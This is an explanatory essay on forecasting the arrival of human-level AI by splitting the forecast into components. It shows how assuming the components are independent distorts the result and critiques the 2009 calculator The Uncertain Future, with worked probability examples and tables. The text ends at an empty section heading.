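# Forecasting AI Timelines from Separate Components, and the Risk of Treating Them as Independent

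## Splitting a forecast into parts and putting the parts together again

People often answer the question "when will human-level AI arrive?" with a single date, such as 2045 or 2090. Human-level AI here means software that can do about the range of intellectual work that people do. The date depends on many beliefs, including how much computers will cost, how hard it is to copy or design a mind, and whether a war might interrupt the research. Someone who hears only the date cannot recover those beliefs. One person may answer 2060 because she expects cheap computers and a very hard scientific problem, while another gives the same date because he expects expensive computers and an easier problem. If they compare only their dates, they will not notice that they disagree about both the computers and the science.

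In decomposition, the forecaster instead splits the question into components, estimates each one, and combines the estimates by a stated rule. A component is any quantity or event that the forecaster estimates separately, such as the chance of a nuclear war before 2050. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009), which introduced a web calculator called The Uncertain Future, gives two reasons for decomposing a forecast. First, people place too much confidence in a specific story that they can easily picture, and separate questions push them to consider events that the story leaves out. Second, two people who disagree about the date can look for the component on which they differ and argue about that.

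Both benefits come from splitting the forecast, but the final date also depends on how the parts are recombined. In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues describe the usual practice as two steps. The analyst first specifies each input, then specifies how the inputs depend on one another. They judge the second step to be perhaps as important as the first, but find that risk analysts have tended to give it considerably less attention.

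### Three terms from computing

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, usually given as about every two years. The chip engineer Gordon Moore first made it in 1965. The trend could end, so forecasters have to estimate how long it will last. They also use the name loosely for a similar trend in computing power per dollar. Doubling every two years multiplies a quantity by 32 in a decade and by about 1,000 in twenty years.

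A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a whole job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A computer that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

Brain emulation means scanning a brain, working out from the scan how its cells connect and behave, and running a detailed simulation of it on a computer. The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. A model that treats each nerve cell as a simple switch needs far less than one that follows the chemistry inside the cell, so a forecaster who doesn't know which is enough has to spread the estimate of computing power over many powers of ten.

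### Describing one component, and the links between two

A forecaster who is unsure of a quantity can give a distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of values. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of human-level AI before 2035, 50% before 2060 and 90% before 2120. The median is the value with half of the probability on either side, here 2060. It doesn't show how widely the distribution is spread, since a second forecaster could have the same median but put the 10% and 90% points at 2055 and 2065.

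Four more terms describe how components are linked. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened; the chance of a storm tomorrow might be 10% in general and 60% given that the barometer has just dropped. Two components are independent when learning one would not change the estimate of the other, as with two tosses of a coin. Correlation is the degree to which two uncertain quantities tend to be high or low together, usually on a scale from −1 to +1. People's heights and weights, for example, are positively correlated. A common cause is a single unknown that affects several components at once, as when a fall in air pressure lowers the barometer and also brings the storm.

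The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives a numerical example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a travelling theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurants. On any night there is a 10% chance that the food is tainted. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill if the food is tainted and a 10% chance if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 17% of 17% of nights, or 2.9%. The true figure is 7.3%, about two and a half times as high. A manager who learns that the leading lady is ill should therefore raise the estimated chance that the leading man is ill from 17% to about 43%.

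Once the manager knows whether the food was tainted, the two illnesses are independent, so news about one actor doesn't change her estimate for the other. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. A forecaster can handle dependence in the same way, by making the common cause a separate component and estimating the others for each of its possible states. This accounts only for the causes the forecaster includes. If the actors also shared a draughty dressing room, their illnesses would still be correlated after the manager had allowed for the food.

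### Combining events

For any two events A and B, the chance that both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and the chance that at least one happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Adding P(A) and P(B) double-counts the cases where both events happen, so the second rule subtracts those cases once. Neither rule assumes independence. If A and B are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), so the first rule becomes P(A) × P(B). The second becomes 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which is one minus the chance that neither happens. With more events, the first rule becomes P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) and so on, where the forecaster estimates the probability of each new event assuming that all the earlier ones have happened.

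A forecast that needs every one of several conditions to hold is conjunctive. Suppose a forecast needs cheap enough computers, a workable software design, and a world peaceful enough for the research to continue, and each has a 50% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If any one of them holds exactly when the other two do, the conditional probabilities of the second and third are both 100%, and the chance that all hold is 50%.

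A disjunctive forecast needs only one of several routes to succeed. Suppose there are three routes to human-level AI, each again with a 50% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all three fail is 12.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If they always succeed or fail together, the second and third routes add nothing to the first, and the chance is 50%.

Positive dependence, where the success of one component makes the others more likely to succeed, raises a conjunctive forecast and lowers a disjunctive one. Successes tend to occur together, so the chance that all the components succeed and the chance that none do both rise, while the chance that only some succeed falls.

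Dependence that is far from perfect can still change the answer a lot. Suppose the three conditions share a common cause, such as heavy investment in the field by governments and companies. The investment has a 50% chance of happening, and each condition has an 80% chance with it and a 20% chance without it, so each still has a 50% chance overall. The chance that all three hold is 51.2% with the investment and 0.8% without it, which averages to 26%, more than double the 12.5% that independence would give. The chain rule gives the same result as 50% × 68% × 76%. The correlation between any two of the conditions, scoring each as one if it holds and zero if it fails, is only 0.36.

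| Relation between three conditions at 50% each | All three hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Shared common cause, as above | 26% | 74% |
| Stand or fall together | 50% | 50% |
| Unknown | 0% to 50% | 50% to 100% |

The last row comes from the Fréchet inequalities, which Ferson and colleagues recommend when the analyst knows nothing about how the conditions depend on one another. However the conditions are related, the chance that all of them hold cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one, and the chance that at least one holds cannot fall below the chance of the most likely one. The ranges reach 0% and 100% only if the conditions tend to exclude one another, as rival projects might if they competed for one budget.

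The more components a forecast has, the more its result depends on the assumption used to combine them. If ten conditions must all be met and each has an 80% chance, the combined chance is 11% if they are independent and 80% if they are always met or missed together. If any one of ten routes is enough and each has a 10% chance, the combined chance is 65% if they are independent and 10% if they always succeed or fail together.

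Many people who entered their beliefs component by component found that the storyline they had thought of as the main one had only a minority of their total probability. Rayhawk and colleagues count this result in favour of decomposition. Some of it is a real correction of overconfidence, but the size of the correction also depends on how dependent the components are. Three components that are each 70% likely to go as expected will all do so 34% of the time if they are independent, and up to 70% of the time if they are not.

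### Combining quantities

Many components are amounts rather than events, and some are uncertain by factors of ten. Base-10 logarithms are convenient for these because an increase of one in the logarithm means multiplying the amount by ten. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The standard deviation measures the spread of that curve, with about two thirds of the probability lying within one standard deviation of the centre.

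Let one component be the computing power that a brain emulation needs, and another the computing power that a project can afford. Suppose that the logarithm of the need has a standard deviation of 2 and the logarithm of the affordable amount a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two logarithms is the shortfall, in powers of ten. If the correlation between the logarithms is r, the variance of the shortfall (the square of its standard deviation) is

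2² + 1² − 2 × r × 2 × 1 = 5 − 4r.

The standard deviation of the difference is then 2.24 when the two are independent, 1.73 at a correlation of +0.5, and 2.65 at −0.5. A positive correlation narrows the spread because the two errors partly cancel. If the need is larger than expected, the affordable amount probably is too. That could happen if a harder problem attracted larger budgets. The correlation would be negative if scientific stagnation kept the programs inefficient and the computers slow.

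The median is the same in all three cases, but the tails differ. Suppose the median shortfall is three powers of ten, a number chosen only for illustration, and the two logarithms follow a joint normal distribution. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years and budgets stay flat, the median wait is about 20 years. The chance of no shortfall, and so no wait, is 9% if the two quantities are independent, 4% if their correlation is +0.5, and 13% if it is −0.5. In each case, the chance of waiting more than about 40 years is the same as the chance of no wait. A reader who looks only at the median would miss the threefold difference in the chance of no wait, which matters to anyone deciding how to prepare for an early arrival.

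Correlation has the opposite effect on a product. A project's total computing power is its budget multiplied by the computing power that a dollar buys, so the logarithms add, and a positive correlation widens the result. With the same two standard deviations as before, a correlation of +0.5 gives a combined standard deviation of 2.65, and −0.5 gives 1.73. Whether ignoring correlation makes a forecast too narrow or too wide therefore depends on how the components enter the formula.

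### Simulation, and dependence that nobody has measured

Real forecasts combine too many components for a short formula to handle, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each component from its distribution, combines the values by the forecast's rule, records the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results approximates the distribution of the answer. In the example above, each round would draw a need and an affordable amount and subtract one logarithm from the other. With independent draws, about 900 of 10,000 rounds would show no shortfall.

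A program that draws a value for each component separately treats the components as independent, whether or not its author meant to assume this. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's policy document *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), a risk assessment is therefore acceptable only if analysts discuss and account for any moderate to strong correlations between inputs, along with their effect on the output.

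Adding a correlation to the program does not fully specify how the components depend on each other, because many patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. Ferson and colleagues took two whole numbers, each equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25, and computed the limits on the distribution of their sum given only that the correlation was zero. The limits were nearly as wide as with no information about dependence, and no tighter at the tails, because quantities with zero correlation can still be dependent. It is easy to overstate what this means in practice, since the limits cover every mathematically possible pattern, including many that no one would believe of a real pair of components. Still, calculating the 4%, 9% and 13% above required assuming a joint bell curve as well as a correlation.

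Ferson and colleagues recommend that analysts start with no assumption about dependence and narrow the range as evidence or argument comes in, instead of following the tradition of assuming independence and looking for reasons to depart from it. The resulting ranges can be too wide to use, such as 0% to 50%, but they reply that even a useless range at least prompts people to find out more. They accept that independence is clearly warranted in many cases, but doubt that an analyst can always remove dependence by modelling its sources. In their example, a dam engineer cannot break rainfall down into independent causes because meteorologists cannot do it either.

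Running more rounds of simulation reduces the random noise in the answer, but it can't correct a poor choice of components or of the rule for combining them, because every round uses the same ones. Doubt about those choices is model uncertainty, which the EPA lists separately from uncertainty about the input numbers. If a forecaster leaves out a route to human-level AI, or samples two linked components as if they were independent, every round will contain that mistake.

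## How a 2009 calculator, The Uncertain Future, built a date for AI from separate beliefs

Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Michael Anissimov, Thomas McCabe and Rolf Nelson presented The Uncertain Future at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain in July 2009. They had built it at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the notes that accompany the code, most of the work dates from the summer of 2008, when Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume also took part. The institute announced the calculator's release on 12 December 2009. Visitors to the website answered a series of questions, mostly by adjusting curves on a graph, and the calculator plotted the probability of human-level AI for each year up to 2070.

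### What its makers objected to

Rayhawk and colleagues distrusted two common ways of forecasting AI. One extends a historical trend, which can break when the conditions behind it change. The other, used by the best-known futurists, describes a single future in detail, but AI depends on so many variables that covering the plausible outcomes would take a great number of scenarios. Their example is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who predicted dates for AI in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) without attaching probabilities to them. They argue that policymakers who rely on such forecasts neglect the broad category of "everything else" and are then open to surprise.

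The Uncertain Future's home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, makes the same complaint more lightly. Nobody can predict that John Smith will invent a particular widget in September 2038 that leads to human-level AI, but people do know that some outcomes are more likely than others. The makers wanted a tool that could represent that kind of knowledge.

The calculator's designers expected that splitting the forecast into separate beliefs would widen the spread of outcomes, help people locate their disagreements, and draw attention to neglected background variables, such as a nuclear war that stops research or a biological technique that produces more able scientists. It would also let a user defer to experts on one component and not on the others. In the paper's example, a user called Bob knows little about nuclear risk, so he takes the experts' figure from a list beside the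 question and uses his own judgement for the subjects he knows.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* makes only a modest claim about accuracy. It argues that two ways of reaching an answer are better than one, because a large gap between a user's direct guess and the calculated result means that at least one of them is wrong. The user may have combined the separate beliefs badly in their head, in which case the calculator helps. But the direct guess may also draw on information that none of those beliefs contains, and the makers do not find it obvious which answer is better in that case. Experiments can test whether splitting a question improves people's judgement.

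### Brain-based AI

The largest part of the calculator deals with AI made by copying the brain, which the makers called neuromorphic AI. The formula in *A5 Math*, the page that explains this part, is a product of three probabilities:

P(brain-based AI by year T) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware in year T) × P(enough neuroscience by year T)

Users entered a single probability that AI is possible in principle, with no date attached, because whether it is possible doesn't change over time. To count as human-level AI, a program had to solve problems and pursue real goals about as competently as a person, but it could lack humour or social sense.

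For neuroscience, users gave a lognormal distribution over the year when people would know enough about the brain to copy it. The makers counted the years from 1950, roughly the start of serious AI work, so a median of 2030 corresponds to 80 years. They chose the lognormal partly because it has a single peak but allows for unlikely extremes.

To use invented numbers, a user might give a 90% chance that AI is possible, and her other answers might imply that by 2050 there is a 70% chance of enough hardware and a 50% chance of enough neuroscience. Her chance of brain-based AI by 2050 would then be 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%.

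Some of the calculator's questions ask for conditional probabilities, which can be multiplied under the chain rule without assuming independence. The makers told users to estimate the brain's computing needs as though brain-based AI were definitely possible, and to estimate the end of Moore's law and the progress of neuroscience as though no war, human enhancement or earlier AI had intervened. But no such instruction links hardware to neuroscience, and the makers concede in their FAQ that a user's uncertainties about the two are not really independent.

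### The hardware test

Users did not enter the hardware probability directly. The calculator worked it out from three other components by asking whether the best-funded project could buy enough computing power:

computing power per dollar × the project's money > computing power needed

Only computing power per dollar changed over the years in this test. Users estimated when Moore's law would end, and the calculator converted that year into a limit on how much computing power a dollar could ever buy. Growth then slowed gradually as it approached the limit, instead of stopping on a particular date.

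The makers placed statements by experts beside each question, often with a button that loaded a distribution for the expert's view. On Moore's law they quoted Pat Gelsinger, then a senior vice president at Intel, who predicted in 2008 that the trend would continue through 2029. Gordon Moore was more cautious in 2005, expecting chips to reach a fundamental limit in another 10 to 20 years. Kurzweil argued that a new technology would take over whenever an old one approached its limit, which the makers took to imply that hardware costs would keep falling exponentially for at least a century.

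Kurzweil also gave the more optimistic estimate of how much computing power a brain needs, 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, which was about the speed of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated from Blue Brain, a project to simulate a small piece of brain tissue in close biological detail, and estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The makers gave Bostrom's figure a standard deviation of three powers of ten, so a thousandfold error in either direction would be unremarkable. At their quoted doubling time of eighteen months for computing power per dollar, the gap between the two central estimates is about 24 years of progress.

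The makers offered a range of funding levels, from $1 million or less if AI researchers went on ignoring general intelligence to $500 million for computers if governments funded a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project. They also gave a middle figure of $30 million, roughly what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent on SpaceShipOne, a private spaceplane.

The table below applies the test to the $30 million project after Moore's law ends, using the middle value of each expert's distribution. An entry of 1 means the project has exactly enough computing power. The stored ceilings have no units and are assumed here to be in FLOP/s per dollar.

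| Computing power the brain needs | Moore's ceiling | Gelsinger's ceiling | Kurzweil's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14.5 FLOP/s (Kurzweil) | 88 | 48,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 10^19.3 FLOP/s (Bostrom) | 0.0014 | 0.76 | 18,000 |

A user who accepts Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's needs gets enough hardware under either view of Moore's law. If she accepts Bostrom's, the hardware is about 700 times too weak under Moore's ceiling and falls just short under Gelsinger's. A budget of $500 million would provide enough in the Gelsinger case, raising the entry from 0.76 to about 13. The calculator compared full distributions rather than only their middle values, so it would have returned a probability for each case instead of a pass or fail.

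The weakest part of the test is its treatment of money. Users gave a distribution for the project's budget, but the calculator drew one value from it and kept that value for every year. A project with $30 million in 2015 therefore still has $30 million in 2065. Users could express uncertainty about the size of the budget, but they had no way to say it would grow, as AI budgets have done. They could only choose a larger figure, which would apply from the start and make early dates too likely. *A5 Math* also draws one value for the brain's computing needs and keeps it for every year, which makes sense if the figure refers to a fixed property of the brain. It makes less sense if programmers learn over time to get the same behaviour from a simpler simulation.

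### What deferring to an expert involved

When a user pressed one of the buttons, the calculator loaded the expert's distribution, which it labeled "our interpretation." Few of the experts had stated a distribution, so the makers had to turn a sentence or two into numbers.

The distribution that the calculator loaded for an expert could differ considerably from the expert's own view. The neurobiologist Steven Rose doubted that anyone could encode the brain's software in a computer, because he suspected that genes, hormones and other processes take part in its computation. The makers summarised the implication as "never". A lognormal distribution over years cannot assign any probability to "never", so the button loaded a median of about 2266. This barely affected the results, because the calculator stopped at 2070 and the distribution gave almost no probability to any earlier year. But a user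 who agreed with Rose had to express her doubt in the question about whether AI is possible, or accept a late date as a substitute.

Kurzweil's view of Moore's law changed more. In the accompanying text, the doubling lasts at least a century, but the ceiling stored under his name allows about 22 more years of it than Gelsinger's, so growth levels off near 2051.

Bob still has reason to defer to experts, because he is probably better off with the makers' interpretation of a specialist's views than with a number of his own. But the makers worked on AI futures and had no special knowledge of neuroscience or chips, and Bob could not tell from the curve how much of it came from them.

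### AI by other designs

People might also build human-level AI from a theory of intelligence, without copying the brain in detail. The Uncertain Future did not split this route into parts, and instead asked users for a lognormal distribution over the year of its arrival. The medians for its selected experts again spanned more than a century. One distribution for the roboticist Hans Moravec had a median of 2020, and one for John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had a median near 2150. McCarthy had said that the necessary ideas might take five years or five hundred, though he doubted they would take five hundred.

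*A6 Math* combines the two routes by the rule for "at least one", on the assumption that they are independent. Suppose the user thinking about 2050 gives other designs a 40% chance. Her chance of human-level AI by either route is

0.315 + 0.40 − 0.315 × 0.40 = 0.589, or 58.9%.

The calculator treats a probability built from five answers the same way as a single direct guess, and here the direct guess is larger. Someone who worked carefully through hardware, budgets and neuroscience could still get a final date that depended mainly on one curve they had not broken into parts. The makers' formulas also apply the probability that AI is possible only to the brain-based route. A user who answered that AI was impossible would get a 0% chance of brain-based AI but, if she left the other curve at 40%, a 40% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

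The formula in *A6 Math* can also slightly understate the chance of AI. The distributions begin in 1950, but the formula adds up the probability only from 2010 onwards and does not redistribute the earlier part. In the distribution stored for Bostrom's view, which has a median of 2050, about 13% of the probability lies before 2010. The formula therefore gives a 21% chance of AI by 2033, but the correct figure is 24%, given that no such AI existed in 2010. The difference disappears for narrower distributions with later medians.

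### Nuclear war and other disasters

Up to this point, the calculator describes a world without major disruptions. Its makers next asked about two kinds of disruption: a nuclear war large enough to set back science worldwide, and any other disaster that would set back progress towards AI by decades or centuries. The second kind included engineered plagues, runaway climate change, economic collapse, a world government that restricted technology, and unknown dangers.

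Users estimated a yearly rate for each kind, once for 2010 and once for 2070, along with their uncertainty about it. The calculator filled in the years between. If the rate is R in every year, the chance of at least one disaster within n years is 1 − e^(−R × n). Suppose that the user enters 1% a year for nuclear war and 0.5% a year for everything else, with no uncertainty about either. Over the 40 years from 2010 to 2050 the chance of nuclear war is 33.0% and the chance of another disaster 18.1%. *A8 Math* combines them as independent events, which gives

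0.330 + 0.181 − 0.330 × 0.181 = 0.451, or 45.1%.

The 1% figure came from Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who had studied the subject for decades and used it as the annual chance of nuclear war between major powers. It had little support. According to the makers' notes beside the question, Hellman had reviewed the literature and found no other estimate of the annual probability, although the makers also cited a Cold War paper that used figures of about 1% to 5%. At 5% a year, the chance of nuclear war within 40 years is 86%. The makers advised users to keep their distributions wide. Their paper imagined Bob deferring to an expert consensus on nuclear risk, but there was hardly a consensus in 2009.

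For other disasters, the astronomer Martin Rees gave the most striking estimate, a 50% chance that humans would become extinct within the century. The makers converted this to a median rate of 0.5% a year, which gives a 39% chance of disaster over a hundred years, somewhat less than Rees's figure. More seriously, Rees's figure includes extinction by nuclear war, so a user who entered Hellman's 1% in the nuclear question and then loaded Rees's figure in the next one would count some of the nuclear risk twice. Splitting a forecast into parts works only if the parts don't overlap, and expert estimates rarely cover exactly the same risks as the questions.

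The disaster questions do include one dependence, between the risks in different years. If the world is more prone to nuclear war in 2010 than the user expected, it will probably be more prone than she expected in 2030 too. *A8 Math* handles this with a single unknown called "disaster-proneness", which the calculator draws once from a bell curve and keeps for every year. If the user's median rate is 1% a year and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of three, a world one standard deviation more prone than expected has a rate of 3% in every year. The calculator averages the results over all levels of disaster-proneness.

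This lowers the chance of disaster below what a user might expect from the average rate. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a year, which averages to 1%. The chance of a disaster within 40 years is 4% at the lower rate and 53% at the higher one, for an average of 29%, compared with 33% for a rate known to be 1%. The average is lower because, at the higher rate, many of the expected disasters would come after the first, and only the first counts. Nuclear war and other disasters each have their own proneness, and the makers assumed that these were independent.

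### Faster research through human enhancement

The next component could make the predicted date for AI earlier. Its main technique was iterated embryo selection, which nobody had yet carried out in humans. Scientists would grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, fertilise the eggs, read the embryos' genes and choose the most promising embryos. They would then grow new eggs and sperm from the chosen embryos and repeat the process, getting several generations of selection without waiting for any child to grow up. Users estimated when the necessary techniques would arrive, how many people would be conceived this way, and how many ordinary scientists each could replace.

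*A9 Math* turns these answers into "science years". The starting point is a constant 100,000 researchers, who together produce one science year per calendar year. Selected children add to this number once they reach 20. Other kinds of enhancement, such as drugs or devices, would act on everybody and so multiply the total:

science years per calendar year = multiplier × (100,000 + extra researcher-equivalents) / 100,000

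If 10,000 selected researchers were working, each worth five ordinary ones, they would add the equivalent of 50,000 researchers to the base. With a multiplier of 1.2 from other enhancements, each calendar year would then contain 1.8 science years. The calculator moved the date of AI earlier to account for the extra progress. For example, if AI would have arrived in 2060 without enhancement, and enhanced researchers had produced ten extra years of progress by 2050, the calculator would put its arrival in 2050.

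The makers assumed that effort scales perfectly, so a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years. This is hard to believe, because some experiments depend on the results of others, and it exaggerates what a sudden rise in numbers could do. They also allowed enhancement to speed up AI research but not further enhancement, which understates what enhancement could do.

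Embryo selection can't have much effect by 2050, because a child conceived after 2030 would still be under 20 and would not yet have contributed anything. The FAQ cites a 2008 report in which a group of experts predicted that human eggs and sperm would be made from stem cells between 2013 and 2018. Even if the first selected children had followed immediately, they would have started work between 2033 and 2038. The illustrative run therefore leaves out enhancement, although a user who expected drugs or devices to have large effects would get an earlier date.

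### The chance that anything ends business as usual

In the final step, *A10 Math* combines AI with disasters, again as independent events and by the rule for "at least one". With the numbers above, the chance of some disruption by 2050 is

0.589 + 0.451 − 0.589 × 0.451 = 0.774, or 77.4%.

The makers treated AI as a disruption because they believed it would transform the world and because they had designed the calculator to run only until a disaster, human-level AI or 2070, whichever came first.

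The user's 58.9% chance of human-level AI by 2050 assumes that no disaster comes first. Her chance of a world with AI and no disaster by 2050 is 0.589 × 0.549, or 32%. In another 27% of cases, both would happen if neither could prevent the other, so what she would see depends on which came first. If AI had the same chance of arriving in each year that it had not already arrived, it would come first in 46% of all cases and a disaster would come first in 31%. If AI is more likely towards the end of the period, as most of the experts believed, the 46% is too high. The combined figure of 77.4% doesn't distinguish between AI coming first and a disaster coming first, although a user would presumably care which it was.

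The calculator's help pages differ on where disasters enter the calculation. In the short explanation of the enhancement step, The Uncertain Future combines the speed-up from enhancement with the chance that a catastrophe halts science, and presents the result as an amended date for AI. The longer *A9 Math* leaves disasters out, and they are added only in *A10 Math*. A user could therefore read the graph for the enhancement step either as allowing for disasters or as giving the probability of AI in a world that avoids them.

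The longer pages are probably the better guide, because they are consistent with each other. If the probability of AI had already been reduced to account for disasters, combining it with the probability of disasters would count them twice. In the illustrative run, using 46% instead of 58.9% would lower the chance of some disruption from 77.4% to about 70%, even though the user's beliefs had not changed.

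### One user's results, and the end of the applet

A user who posted results in a thread called *The Uncertain Future* on the web forum LessWrong got a 70% chance of brain-based AI by 2070 and about a 90% chance of AI of any kind. Together, these imply about a 67% chance for other designs. The chance of a catastrophe that halted progress by 2070 was about 48%. Leaving enhancement aside, the calculator's last formula would give a 95% chance that something ended business as usual by 2070. The user read the median date for such an event as about 2029, and noticed that a later one was more likely to be AI.

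The user had mostly drawn wide distributions, meant to contain nearly all the values suggested by the experts quoted beside the questions. This fits the makers' advice in the FAQ to widen estimates because people tend to be overconfident. The makers also warned that people's guesses drift towards whatever number they have just seen. Drawing a curve around the experts' values avoids overconfidence but leaves the user's guesses open to this drift, so the results depend heavily on whom the makers chose to quote.

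The user did not fully endorse the numbers, and some of the reasons go to the structure of the calculator:

- A small nuclear exchange might speed up research by frightening governments into military spending, but the calculator only let nuclear war stop research.
- Parents might select children for superficial qualities, with the result that research declined. The user tried to enter this belief and found that the line ran off the bottom of the graph.
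- There were no questions about energy use per person, or about the growing reliance of a connected economy on automated trading that might contain errors.
- The graphs ended at 2070, which encouraged the user to treat that year as the end of time.

The complaint about energy is only partly fair. The makers had quoted a writer who expected a peak in oil production to end technological development, but they placed the quotation under non-nuclear disasters. A user could therefore enter scarce energy as a sudden catastrophe, but not as something that gradually slowed research. The first two objections are harder to answer. In both cases the user had a definite belief about how one component affected AI, but the makers had already built the direction of that effect into the model's structure, and users could change only the numbers.

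Rayhawk and colleagues had hoped to remove that restriction later. They described the calculator as a simplified trial and planned a platform where different people could add their own variables and causal links. They intended to use Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable's probabilities depend on the state of its causes. Such a diagram could have represented most of what the LessWrong user wanted to express, including the links between components that the released version left out.

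The released version did not last long. It ran as a Java applet, a small program inside the web page, and visitors needed Java 6 or later. Another person in the LessWrong thread reported that boxes reverted to their old values and that the explanations disappeared after about the sixth question, and gave up. Someone put the code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, on 27 April 2012. According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, the last change to that copy came two days later. By 2013 a commenter was calling Java in the browser effectively dead and asking for a version that did not need it.

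## Which of the calculator's variables depend on one another

The calculator multiplies its users' probabilities as if they were independent, although its makers knew that the beliefs behind them were not. Three of the pages that explain the mathematics, *A6 Math*, *A8 Math* and *A10 Math*, introduce independence with the words "conveniently enough". The FAQ for The Uncertain Future lists the assumption of independence first among the model's inaccuracies, because it is easy to think of information that would change a user's assessment of several variables at once.

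They gave examples but no numbers, so we can use estimates from the user in the illustrative run. For 2050, she gave a 90% chance that AI is possible, 70% that a project can afford enough hardware, 50% that neuroscience has come far enough, and 40% that someone builds AI by another design.

### The level of detail in a brain model

The makers' main example is how finely a program has to copy the brain. If it must reproduce individual neurons, the project needs a very large computer, very good scans and a lot of neuroscience. If a coarse copy is enough, the project needs less of all three. A user who learned how fine the copy must be would therefore revise her hardware and neuroscience estimates in the same direction.

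Under the formula in *A5 Math*, she has a 35% chance of both conditions and so a 31.5% chance of brain-based AI. If the neuroscience were never ready without the hardware, the chance of both would be 50%, the smaller of her two figures, and the chance of brain-based AI would be 45%. If the conditions overlapped as little as possible, the chance of both would be 20%, the amount by which 70% and 50% together exceed 100%, and the chance of brain-based AI would be 18%.

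She gives the same answers in all three cases. The cases differ only in the chance of enough neuroscience given enough hardware, which the calculator has no input for. That chance is 50% under independence, 71% under full alignment and 29% under full opposition.

A more believable case lies between these limits. Suppose there is an even chance that a coarse copy is enough. If it is, she gives hardware a 95% chance and neuroscience a 75% chance. Otherwise, she gives them 45% and 25%. Her overall figures are still 70% and 50%, but the chance of both is now 41%, and the chance of brain-based AI rises to 37%.

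| Relation between hardware and neuroscience | Both ready by 2050 | Brain-based AI by 2050 | AI by either route by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 20% | 18% | 51% |
| Independent | 35% | 31.5% | 59% |
| Linked by the level of detail, as above | 41% | 37% | 62% |
| Fully aligned | 50% | 45% | 67% |

The makers considered only cases where the needs for hardware and neuroscience rise and fall together, but arguably needing less of one could mean needing more of the other. Copying a brain down to its molecules takes an enormous computer but doesn't require knowing which details matter. With a smaller computer, researchers have to learn what they can leave out, which takes more neuroscience. The link the makers assumed is probably stronger, since their neuroscience question also covered brain scanning, which gets harder as the detail gets finer. Still, the direction is debatable,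 and a user might reasonably want to choose it.

### The general pace of technology

Society may have a general rate of progress that users are unsure about, or a user may be too optimistic about every technology. In either case, the user's dates would all tend to be wrong in the same direction. The makers conclude that the calculator gives too little probability to both very early AI and long stagnation.

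This depends on how the components combine. Suppose the same user gives hardware, neuroscience and other designs chances of 30%, 10% and 15% by 2030, and 90%, 80% and 70% by 2070. Now suppose technology in general advances either fast or slowly, with equal probability. In the fast world, her figures are 50%, 18% and 25% for 2030, and 98%, 95% and 90% for 2070. In the slow world, they are 10%, 2% and 5% for 2030, and 82%, 65% and 50% for 2070. Each fast figure and its slow counterpart average to her original answer.

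| Outcome | Independent | Shared pace |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-based AI by 2030 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| AI by either route by 2030 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| No brain-based AI by 2070 | 35.2% | 34.1% |
| No AI by either route by 2070 | 10.6% | 13.8% |

For AI by either route, both tails grow, although the early one barely does. Brain-based AI needs both hardware and neuroscience, so the fast world helps it a lot, but the two routes now tend to succeed in the same worlds, which cancels much of the gain. By 2070, the more important effect is that a slow world holds back both routes. For brain-based AI alone, the late tail gets slightly thinner, so the makers' conclusion doesn't hold for every part of their model.

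The table takes the hardware figures as given. Within the hardware test, shared optimism makes the true spread wider at both ends, as the makers describe. An optimist expects a brain model to need little computing power and a dollar to buy a lot of it, so the errors in the two estimates add up instead of cancelling.

Computer hardware also links the two routes more directly, because AI of any design runs on it, but the calculator had a hardware question only for the brain-based route. If cheap computing determines whether each route succeeds, the chance of AI by either route falls from the 58.9% that independence gives towards 40%, the larger of the two separate figures. A user who corrected only for the link between hardware and neuroscience would raise her total, even though also correcting for the link between the routes might lower it.

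The makers advised users to widen their distributions and suggested retaking the questionnaire, since averaging guesses made at different times can improve accuracy. Neither does much to correct optimism that affects several answers at once. If the calculator draws from the distributions independently, their errors will still partly cancel even when the distributions are wide, and someone who is optimistic the first time will probably be optimistic the next. The makers also chose the lognormal curve partly because it results from multiplying many independent factors, but a general pace of technology would affect many of those factors together.

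### A world that is more or less prone to disaster

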